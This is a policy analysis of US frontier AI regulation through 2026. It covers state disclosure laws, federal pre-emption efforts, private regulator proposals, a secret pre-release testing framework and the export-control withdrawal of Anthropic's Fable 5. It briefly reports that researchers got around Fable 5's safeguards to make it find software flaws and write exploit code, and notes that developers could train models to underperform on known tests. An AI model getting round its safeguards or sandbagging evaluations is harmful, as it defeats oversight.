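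In reply to most of this, the bureau argued that makers of military equipment, surveillance satellites and security software already used AI, so the government needed to know who was building the most capable models and whether the defence industry could get them. The government needed the test results because the armed forces cannot depend on a model that fails unpredictably, and information about security because an enemy might sabotage or manipulate a model. The bureau also argued that the defence industry had to prepare for adversaries who used such models to develop weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) added that the bureau had a long history of surveying defence industries.

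The bureau probably had the better argument on the wording of section 705, since Congress wrote the power broadly and left much to the president's discretion. Its last point is the weakest, because the defence industry might want to prepare for almost any danger. No court had to decide whether the rule was lawful. Public comments closed on 11 October 2024, and the administration left office without issuing a final version. It also left unfinished a companion rule that would have made American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. That rule rested on the president's emergency economic powers instead of the DPA.

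### The revocation and what survived it

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. His order also cancelled many of Biden's other measures, as the law firm Wiley explained in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025). A freeze on new regulations the same day stopped work on both proposed rules. Within the week, he ordered officials to review everything done under Biden's order and to suspend or revoke whatever did not serve American dominance in AI.

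Rescinding the order left much in place. Agencies had already finished much of the guidance and research required under it. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, expected that work to stay in place unless agencies replaced it, according to IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*. The AI Safety Institute also continued, because the Commerce Department had created it using the department's own long-standing powers. But the institute had no statute of its own, and the department could have closed it. More than 45 companies, universities and other groups had supported establishing it in law.

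The voluntary commitments stayed in place too, because they had never been part of the order Trump revoked, although Americans for Responsible Innovation wondered whether the companies would keep to them. In September 2025, eight months after the revocation, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) found the order's reporting rule still on the Commerce Department's agenda, at the "final rule stage".

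The parts that lasted did not force developers to do anything. The reporting requirement, the only part of the order that did, ended in less than fifteen months. A final rule would have been harder to remove because the department would have had to repeal it separately, but a president who disliked the rule could have ordered the repeal. Section 705 remained available to any later president for as long as Congress kept the DPA in effect. The DPA had given Biden's order its legal force, but it did not oblige his successor to keep requiring reports. Only a new statute could have done that, and Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* noted that Congress had struggled to pass one and that some states had begun to write their own rules.

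## State laws, the federal effort to block them, and plans for competing private regulators, 2025 to early 2026

After Trump revoked Biden's order, two states passed laws that required developers to report on their frontier models. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December, eight days after Trump had ordered federal officials to fight such laws.

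### What California and New York require

SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours in some cases. The law firm ZwillGen describes these incidents as model behaviour that causes, or creates a material risk of, death, serious injury or loss of control over the system. Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, which gives the state some information about unreleased systems. Employers may not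 stop certain employees from disclosing serious dangers or violations of the law.

Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, they made the assessments of internal use confidential, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill.

SB 53's most important change from the voluntary commitments of 2023 is what a company can be punished for. According to a California Legislature analysis, this includes failing to publish or send a required document, making a false statement that the law prohibits, and failing to follow the company's own framework. A developer breaks the law if it promises in its framework to test whether each model can help with biological weapons and then skips the test. But the company still writes the framework, and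 a vague one is easier to follow. SB 53 sets no safety standard for models and gives the state no procedure for delaying a release.

Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, complaining that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, made the law very similar to California's and postponed its effective date to 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* records that they also reduced the penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

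| | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Large developers | Annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | The same, and disclose ownership |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
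| Enforcement | State attorney general | State attorney general and Department of Financial Services |

A million-dollar fine is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's yearly revenue, so companies probably worry more about bad publicity and repeated violations than about any single fine.

New York and California also differ in who can change the rules. New York gave its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, broad authority to write rules as well as enforce them, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. California's Department of Technology will review the state law's definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. New York should be able to adapt faster if its financial regulator can find people who understand frontier models.

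Both laws can affect developers well outside the states that passed them. The RAISE Act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and few developers would want to give up customers there.

### The executive order of 11 December 2025

Trump's advisers and allies tried several times to get Congress to block state AI laws, but failed. Trump then signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI US policy. The order argued that start-ups would struggle to follow 50 sets of state rules, that some states were forcing companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some were regulating business outside their borders. It named only one state law, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination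 in automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing.

The order gave the Attorney General 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of onerous state laws, some of which it would refer to the task force. The list had to include laws that require models to alter truthful outputs and laws that might force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. SB 53 and the RAISE Act could fall into the second group because they mostly require disclosure.

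States on the list could also lose federal money. Congress had funded a programme to extend high-speed internet, and under the order, officials were to deny listed states their remaining money from it, except what was for building networks. S&P Global Market Intelligence estimated that billions of dollars were at risk. Other agencies had to consider whether they could withhold discretionary grants unless a state agreed not to enforce its AI law.

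The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was also to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides a state law that requires models to alter truthful answers. Presidential advisers were to draft a bill for Congress. The bill could not override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most rules on data centres, or rules on a state's own use of AI.

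None of this cancelled a state law. Under the Constitution, valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law, but the federal law normally has to be a statute or a rule that an agency makes under a statute. An executive order that directs officials and rests on no AI statute does not qualify. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* compares the order with airline deregulation, where Congress prohibited states from regulating prices, routes and services. Congress has passed no such prohibition for AI, although bills introduced in 2026 would create one. Developers therefore have to obey a state law until a court blocks it or the state repeals it.

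Phil Weiser, Colorado's attorney general, went further in MS NOW's *Justice Department launches "task force" to attack state regulation of AI*, saying that without Congress the president had no independent authority to challenge state AI laws or punish states for passing them. Weiser was defending one of those laws, and he overstated the limits on challenging them. The Justice Department can ask a court to strike down a state law that violates the Constitution, regardless of the president's AI policy. His claim about punishing states is stronger, because Congress sets the conditions on federal grants and officials can add only those that the statute allows. This is presumably why the order directed officials to go as far as federal law permits.

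The FCC has a similar difficulty. Its rules can override state law only within the authority Congress has given it, and Congress created it to regulate communications. Even an unsound legal threat can have an effect, however. A state legislature that depends on broadband money may drop an AI bill rather than spend years in court finding out whether the federal government could withhold the funds.

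### What the task force has done

Pam Bondi, then the Attorney General, set up the task force on 9 January 2026 in a memo described in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. Its members came from the Justice Department's senior offices and Civil Division.

The department first went to court over Colorado's law. Elon Musk's xAI sued the state on 9 April 2026, and the department moved to join the case on 24 April. It did not immediately answer when reporters asked whether the suit was part of the task force's work, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

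The Justice Department mainly argued that Colorado's law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because it made companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes between races and sexes while permitting some discrimination intended to promote diversity. This argument did not rely on the December order. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* reports that the department also attacked the law's disclosure requirements as compelled speech. The equal protection argument would be of little use against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but the compelled speech argument could be used against both.

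The court never had to rule on either argument. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved an agreement between xAI and the state that Colorado would not enforce the law until the court had ruled on a later request from xAI to block it. On 14 May Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one that mainly requires giving people notice and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The federal government was at most partly responsible for this. Colorado had already postponed the original law by five months, and the replacement followed recommendations from a working group that the governor had convened the previous autumn. The lawsuit may have hurried the legislature along, but many of its members already wanted to change the law.

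Colorado appears to be the only state whose AI law the department has challenged in court, and that law was about discrimination, not frontier models. Other states were not obviously deterred. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after the president warned them not to. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) pointed out that the administration's new proposal against state AI laws, made in July, still singled out Colorado's original statute although the state had repealed it.

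The task force, whose only job was to fight state laws, no longer exists as a separate unit. On 13 October 2026 Todd Blanche, by then Attorney General, merged it into a larger Super Intelligence Task Force, which the department announced on 5 November. (Trump had told agencies in September to call AI "super intelligence".) According to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, the new body took over the old one's staff and open matters. It coordinates the department's civil lawsuits over AI, including any against states, and also oversees cases against foreign governments, criminal gangs and fraudsters who misuse the technology.

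### Private regulators that compete for customers

SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave each company to write its own safety framework. Other proposals would give that work to independent private bodies, licensed by the government, which would compete to regulate AI companies.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their scheme, the government decides what results it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every company the law covers must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and switch. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency, which gives them a reason to invent better methods, perhaps using AI to monitor AI.

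Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposed a voluntary version of this. A legislature would first create a commission of officials with AI expertise and outside members appointed by politicians. The commission would license private bodies that were technically competent and independent of the industry. It would have no broad power to write its own rules, because Ball wanted to limit political interference.

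Each private body would then publish safety and security standards. A developer that wanted to join would choose a body, show that it met the standards and receive a certificate. The body would then audit the developer once a year. Ball proposed certifying whole companies instead of individual models, because developers update their models almost weekly and definitions based on computing power had already excluded some of the most capable ones.

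In return, the company would gain protection from certain tort lawsuits, in which people sue whoever wrongfully caused them injury or loss. If a criminal used a certified company's model to defraud someone, the victim could not sue the company in tort. The protection would not cover harm from the company's own use of a model, such as theft by an experimental system that had escaped. It also would not cover claims under civil rights or consumer protection statutes, or protect a company that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

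The company would lose this protection if it broke the standards and the private body withdrew its certificate. The commission would audit the private bodies and periodically renew their licences, and it could revoke the licence of a body that had been negligent, for instance by ignoring violations. Every company certified by that body would then lose its protection at once.

Ball's case for the exchange depends on his view that lawsuits are a poor way to regulate AI development. He argues that judges and juries with no special knowledge would write the first standards, in whatever order cases arrived. Victims would sue the richest company involved, which might not be the one most at fault. Developers of open-weight models would be especially exposed, because a court could always find that a closed model would have allowed stronger safeguards. Ball also points out that nobody can sue a telephone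 company for a fraud committed over its lines.

The telephone comparison supports the proposal less than it seems to, because many of the industries with this protection are, as Ball acknowledges, among the most heavily regulated in the country. An AI company would receive similar protection for meeting standards it had chosen from several competing sets, and the victim of the fraud would bear the loss. To soften this, Ball suggests that the protection could stop at a certain level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage, or that a certificate could create only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove.

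State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced a similar bill in California, SB 813, in 2025 with the support of Fathom, a non-profit organisation where Ball was a fellow. The original bill would have had the state's attorney general license the private bodies, and would have given certified developers a defence against suits for personal injury and property damage. The legislature did not pass it that year. A state can adopt such a scheme because tort law is mostly state law, but for the same reason its protection may be of little use to a company sued in another state. Ball preferred a federal version.

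### Would companies choose the most lenient regulator?

Companies that can choose their regulator may choose the least demanding one, and regulators that need customers may lower their standards to attract them. Credit rating agencies are a worrying precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, several agencies competed for business from the banks whose securities they rated, and gave top ratings to mortgage investments that later collapsed.

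Ball's answer is the collective penalty. Suppose two developers use a lenient body, and one releases a badly supervised model that causes major harm. If the commission revokes the body's licence, the other developer loses its protection too. Careful companies therefore have a reason to avoid a body with careless clients. They also have reputations to protect, since a bank or hospital buying an AI system may want a certificate it can trust.

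This should discourage some companies, but a lenient body saves its clients money every year, while the loss of its licence is only a possibility. The commission might also hesitate to revoke the licence of a body that had certified most of the industry, because so many companies would lose their protection. The most popular body would then be the safest to join, however lax it was. Ball accepts that revocation is a blunt instrument and expects the commission to reserve it for serious misconduct, which makes that hesitation more likely.

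Much would also depend on whether companies lost protection for harms that had already happened, which Ball doesn't specify. If they lost it only for future harms, a company could move to another body and carry on much as before. Regular audits by the commission are probably a better safeguard than the collective penalty, because they can catch a lax body before anyone is hurt. But the commission would need enough experts to judge the private bodies' work, and a shortage of such experts in government is one of the reasons for using private bodies.

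Because FINRA is a single SRO with compulsory membership, a broker that dislikes its rules cannot switch to a more lenient regulator or go without one. Under Ball's plan, a developer that lost its certificate could keep selling the same model and defend itself in court if sued. A developer could also decline to join from the start, and those with the weakest safety practices would have the most reason to do so. NASD had a similar problem with brokers who stayed out, until Congress made membership compulsory.

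Competition between regulators has an advantage when nobody is sure how best to test a model. Several bodies can try different methods, or specialise in open-weight models or robotics, whereas a single SRO that adopts a poor test imposes it on everyone. Hadfield and Clark's version keeps this advantage and requires every company to have a regulator. Companies could still switch to a more lenient one, so the government would have to notice the leniency in time.

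## The June 2026 executive order and its unpublished framework for reviewing models

The Trump administration opposed most new duties for AI developers while states passed disclosure laws and scholars designed private regulators. But in June 2026 it asked developers to let the government test their most capable models before release, because new models had become alarmingly good at finding ways to break into computers.

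### Mythos and the order that Trump nearly signed in May

Anthropic announced the first of these models, Mythos, in April 2026. Such models can find flaws in important software that people have overlooked for years. It matters a great deal who gets the model first, because defenders need to repair these flaws before attackers use them to break in. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected partners so they could strengthen their defences before it became more widely available, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

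One company's caution could not protect anyone for long. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos and Chinese laboratories were racing to catch up. Two months earlier the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic by declaring it a "supply chain risk". Now the White House was looking for a way to let agencies use the company's new models, and was considering an executive order on testing.

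A draft of the order would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before its developer released it to other partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May with technology executives present, but the event was called off a few hours beforehand. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) attributed this to objections from a top adviser and some of the executives, and to Trump's reluctance to regulate AI. On 2 June he privately signed a version that allowed 30 days.

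Little else had changed, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the order "practically the same document". The shorter period still matters to developers because 90 days is longer than a whole product cycle, as *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier* pointed out. It also leaves testers a third of the time to find out what a model can do.

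### The tests that CAISI already ran

The government was already testing unreleased models when Trump signed the order. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements with CAISI, and on 5 May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the older agreements to fit the administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that the public had not yet seen, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the part of the Commerce Department to which CAISI belongs.)

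Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with weakened safeguards or none. A normal version may refuse to attack a network, and the testers need to know what the model could do for someone who got around the refusal. Experts from other agencies can join the tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the earlier agreements left out some frontier developers and did nothing to make the testing transparent to the public. CAISI is also small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story carried by América TeVé. The centre hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

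### What section 3 provides

Much of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns defence against hackers. It gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening their own networks and required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The White House launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* questioned putting the Treasury in charge, because much of the government's cyber expertise is in agencies that have only a consulting role under the order.

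Section 3, which deals with the models themselves, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days, until 1 August, to complete two tasks. The NSA is the military agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

They first had to develop a classified benchmarking process to test how well a model can carry out or assist cyberattacks. The process also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting other officials. The wording does not make clear whether this means setting the threshold or applying it to a particular model, but the order names nobody else to apply it.

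A developer could work out in advance whether its model would meet Biden's threshold, which counted operations, but it cannot easily predict a score on a secret test. The new threshold also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help somebody make a biological weapon would not meet it.

The officials' other task was to design a voluntary framework under which developers "would be able to" do the following:

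- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", with protection for trade secrets;
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can improve the security of critical infrastructure.

This is close to what Anthropic had done on its own with Mythos, except that the government now gets access first and helps choose who gets it next.

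Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This does not rule out all restrictions on new models, because the disclaimer covers only that section and another clause preserves agencies' existing statutory powers.

The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, a limit that presidents routinely include. A developer therefore cannot use the order to challenge the NSA's decision about its model, and a hospital that wants early access cannot use it to demand a place among the trusted partners.

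The order's only stated legal basis is the president's authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States". Unlike Biden's reporting requirement, section 3 invokes no statute that would require developers to comply.

### One model's path through the process

Suppose a developer plans to release a model to trusted partners on 1 November 2026 and to the public on 1 December. If it uses the whole procedure, the dates might look like this.

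| Date | Step | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | The developer asks whether its unfinished model is a covered frontier model | It need not ask, and the order contains no penalty |
| 20 September | The NSA director decides that the model is covered | It cannot veto the decision or appeal under the order, but the decision creates no duty |
| 2 October | The government receives access, for 30 days at most | It may offer fewer days or none, and section 3 gives officials no way to compel it |
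| 20 October | Officials report a dangerous ability and ask for stronger safeguards | It may leave the model unchanged, because the order sets no standard that a model must meet |
| 25 October | The developer and the government choose the trusted partners | It may choose them alone or do without them, and the order has no procedure for settling a disagreement |
| 1 December | The developer releases the model to the public | It needs no approval, so there is nothing to refuse |

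The 30-day period ends with the release to partners on 1 November. The order sets no length for the stage between that release and the public one, so a developer that followed every step could keep its model from the public for much longer than 30 days. Many news reports instead describe the period as the last 30 days before public release.

If the officials found that the model could break into a bank's network without help, they could warn the bank and use the clearinghouse to get the flaw repaired, but they could not use section 3 to delay the model's release. The developer might still agree to wait, because it sells to the government or fears what officials could do under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and critics have since argued that review is compulsory in practice.

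### What is known of the framework

Officials finished the framework by the beginning of August and went over it at the White House on 4 August with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller firms. The White House did not publish the text. Most of what the public knows comes from people briefed on the meetings who spoke to reporters, chiefly for Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026).

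By their account, a covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses a risk to national security. The framework apparently defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor the risk. It may therefore cover more than hacking, the only ability section 3 mentions, but a developer would have trouble working out whether it applied.

During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of everyone who used it and limited access for the developer's own employees. Nolan (2026) noted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that this could address a gap in many earlier proposals, which ignored what companies do with unreleased models internally. However, a company that relies on its newest model for research might lose much of its use for a month. Perhaps for that reason, officials encouraged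 companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testers would then see something close to the final product, but the developer would have less time to fix any problems they found.

The framework leaves out open-weight models and expressly does not restrict them after release. That exempts the Chinese models that worry Washington most, although their developers probably would not have joined a voluntary American process anyway. Some American developers of open models feared that customers would prefer closed models because the government appeared to have approved them. According to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026), officials told companies at the meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework.

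Companies have taken part in reviews before and since. Google said in July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, as Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. In early September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its new Astra model and called the process "productive". Outsiders know about these reviews only because the companies disclosed them. Neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results of a review or even confirm that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

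### How much of the process needs to be secret

There are good reasons to classify the tests. A realistic hacking test may use unpatched flaws, and publishing it would reveal them to attackers. Developers who knew the questions could also train a model to do badly on them. In a letter to the White House, Senator Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, supported the NSA's role, citing the agency's expertise and the danger that foreign governments would steal or sabotage American technology.

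Budd's main purpose, however, was to ask the White House to let CAISI keep publishing. Days after the order, officials had reportedly told the centre to stop releasing its findings. CAISI had earlier described security weaknesses in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and Budd argued that such reports help American businesses avoid unsafe products. Secrecy about American models therefore also left the public with less information about foreign models.

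The case for hiding the rest of the process is much weaker. The order requires secrecy only for the benchmarking, and the administration has not claimed that the framework itself is classified. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", but that remark gives no security reason for withholding the framework.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments may review dangerous technology before release and that some technical details should stay secret. In reply to the White House, she points to export controls. For decades the government has published the encryption key length or processor speed at which these controls apply, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A company can therefore tell whether it needs permission without learning how officials would attack its product.

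De Mooy wants the government to answer five questions in public:

- what makes a model covered;
- how long a review can last, and what happens when the time runs out;
- who chooses the organisations that get early access, and by what criteria;
- how a developer can challenge a decision;
- what the public will learn, and when.

The comparison with encryption is imperfect on thresholds, because key length is a fixed number, while an AI model's hacking ability depends partly on the tools and instructions people give it. De Mooy suggests publishing which kinds of ability trigger a review, or using computing power as a rough screen. Any public threshold would need frequent revision.

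Her other questions do not raise this difficulty, because the government could publish a deadline or name the official who hears appeals without revealing how the NSA tests models. De Mooy proposes that a developer be free to release its model when the review period ends, unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why. Developers already have that freedom under the text of the order, so publishing the rule would mainly stop officials from informally extending reviews. She also proposes that the government publish yearly figures on the number, length and outcomes of reviews.

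The choice of trusted partners may be the part of the framework that most needs to be public. By De Mooy's count, roughly 100 organisations had early access in August, with no published criteria for selecting them. Early access helps a bank fix its systems before criminals can attack them, but it could also give a favoured company a head start on its competitors. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical case in which officials give a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election and withhold it from the Democrats. There is no evidence that this has happened, but it would be hard to know without a public list of partners.

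Secrecy also makes a voluntary scheme less useful. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that companies that officials had not briefed might stay out because they knew too little about the scheme. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, observed that the firms that had read the rules were mostly large, and reported that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the text published.

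On 7 August, the non-profit organisation Protect Democracy asked four government bodies for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of participating companies. It sued on 1 September, after none of the four had produced a document. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argued that businesses were making irreversible investments under rules they could not see, and that California's legislators had to vote on AI standards without knowing what the federal government was already doing. The two sides reached an agreement later in September.

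In October, most of the basic questions about the framework were still open. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered, who had seen it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose institute tests American models before release. If the framework restricted sharing, an allied government could lose its early warning of a dangerous model because of a rule it had not seen.

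In early November the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents despite the September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. CAISI was also becoming somewhat less independent of the White House. The administration had renamed it CAISSI, adding the word "superintelligence", and had asked its officials to report informally to a White House office. The framework was still unpublished in early December, when the administration's task force met AI companies to set deadlines under a separate agreement, the 29 September accord.

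## Export controls used to withdraw released models, June and July 2026

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order on voluntary testing, Anthropic released the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company cut off foreign users, and Anthropic withdrew both models for all users. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

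### From the release to the withdrawal

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 used the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that blocked requests related to hacking. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a few partners for defensive work. The American and British governments both helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

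Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reported that the letter required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Foreign nationals meant people who were neither US citizens nor permanent residents, including some of Anthropic's staff. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council. It had no reliable way to check its users'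 nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

### The government's account and the company's

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March, gave the fullest version of the government's case. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown that Fable 5's safeguards could fail in a way that made a cyberweapon usable. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused because it put its consumer product ahead of safety. In a Politico report cited by the Atlantic Council, an unnamed White House official said that the administration had pleaded with Anthropic for hours to cooperate and had used export controls only as "a last resort".

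Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details and that officials had described the evidence to it only verbally. In its view, the weakness was narrow and had exposed a few minor flaws that were already known. It objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people on these grounds, arguing that the same standard, applied to everyone, would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws in later tests. Every model the company tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could also write code that exploited one of them.

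Anthropic has better evidence than the government about the size of the danger, although much of it comes from the company's own tests. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported its view in an open letter, and the government has published nothing to rebut it. It is harder to judge who behaved unreasonably on 12 June, because both accounts could be largely true. A company might well refuse to withdraw its main product over a problem that officials had only described to it.

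The government also had a concern that fits export law much better. It objected that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, but Fable 5 stayed blocked. The new letter also exempted those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of organisations "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported.

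Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that stopped the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests than before. CAISI tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, which had led another part of its department to act. By Anthropic's account, CAISI agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the letter. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Even with the controls lifted, Mythos 5 would still go only to approved American organisations.

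Anthropic described its own commitments in more detail:

- early access for government testers to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, and to its safeguards;
- quick notice to the government of serious ways around those safeguards;
- staff and computing power for joint research;
- work with the government and competitors on a shared, voluntary standard.

Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but Anthropic agreed to the rest while its best models were off the market. The Atlantic Council points out that the two sides negotiated in private, whereas the department explains many of its export restrictions in the Federal Register. Another developer in the same position would therefore not know what it would need to offer.

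### What export law allows

The department's power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Regulations under the act cover technical information as well as goods. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". A company that shows a controlled chip design to an Indian engineer in California may need the same licence as if it had sent the design to India.

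Normally the department publishes a rule listing what needs a licence. It can also send an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Nvidia received such a letter in 2022. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says these letters usually concern specific customers who might be involved in weapons programmes, and calls the breadth of Anthropic's letter unprecedented.

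A wilful violation of the act is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Civil fines can reach $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The department can also bar violators from exporting. If each foreign customer's use of Fable 5 counted as a separate violation, the fines could have grown very quickly, which helps explain why Anthropic did not try to sort its users first.

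A company is also less likely than usual to win in court, because the act exempts the department's export decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies make decisions and how courts review them. A company can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or went beyond what the export statute allows. It cannot argue that the department acted arbitrarily or without enough evidence, which would have been Anthropic's most natural complaint.

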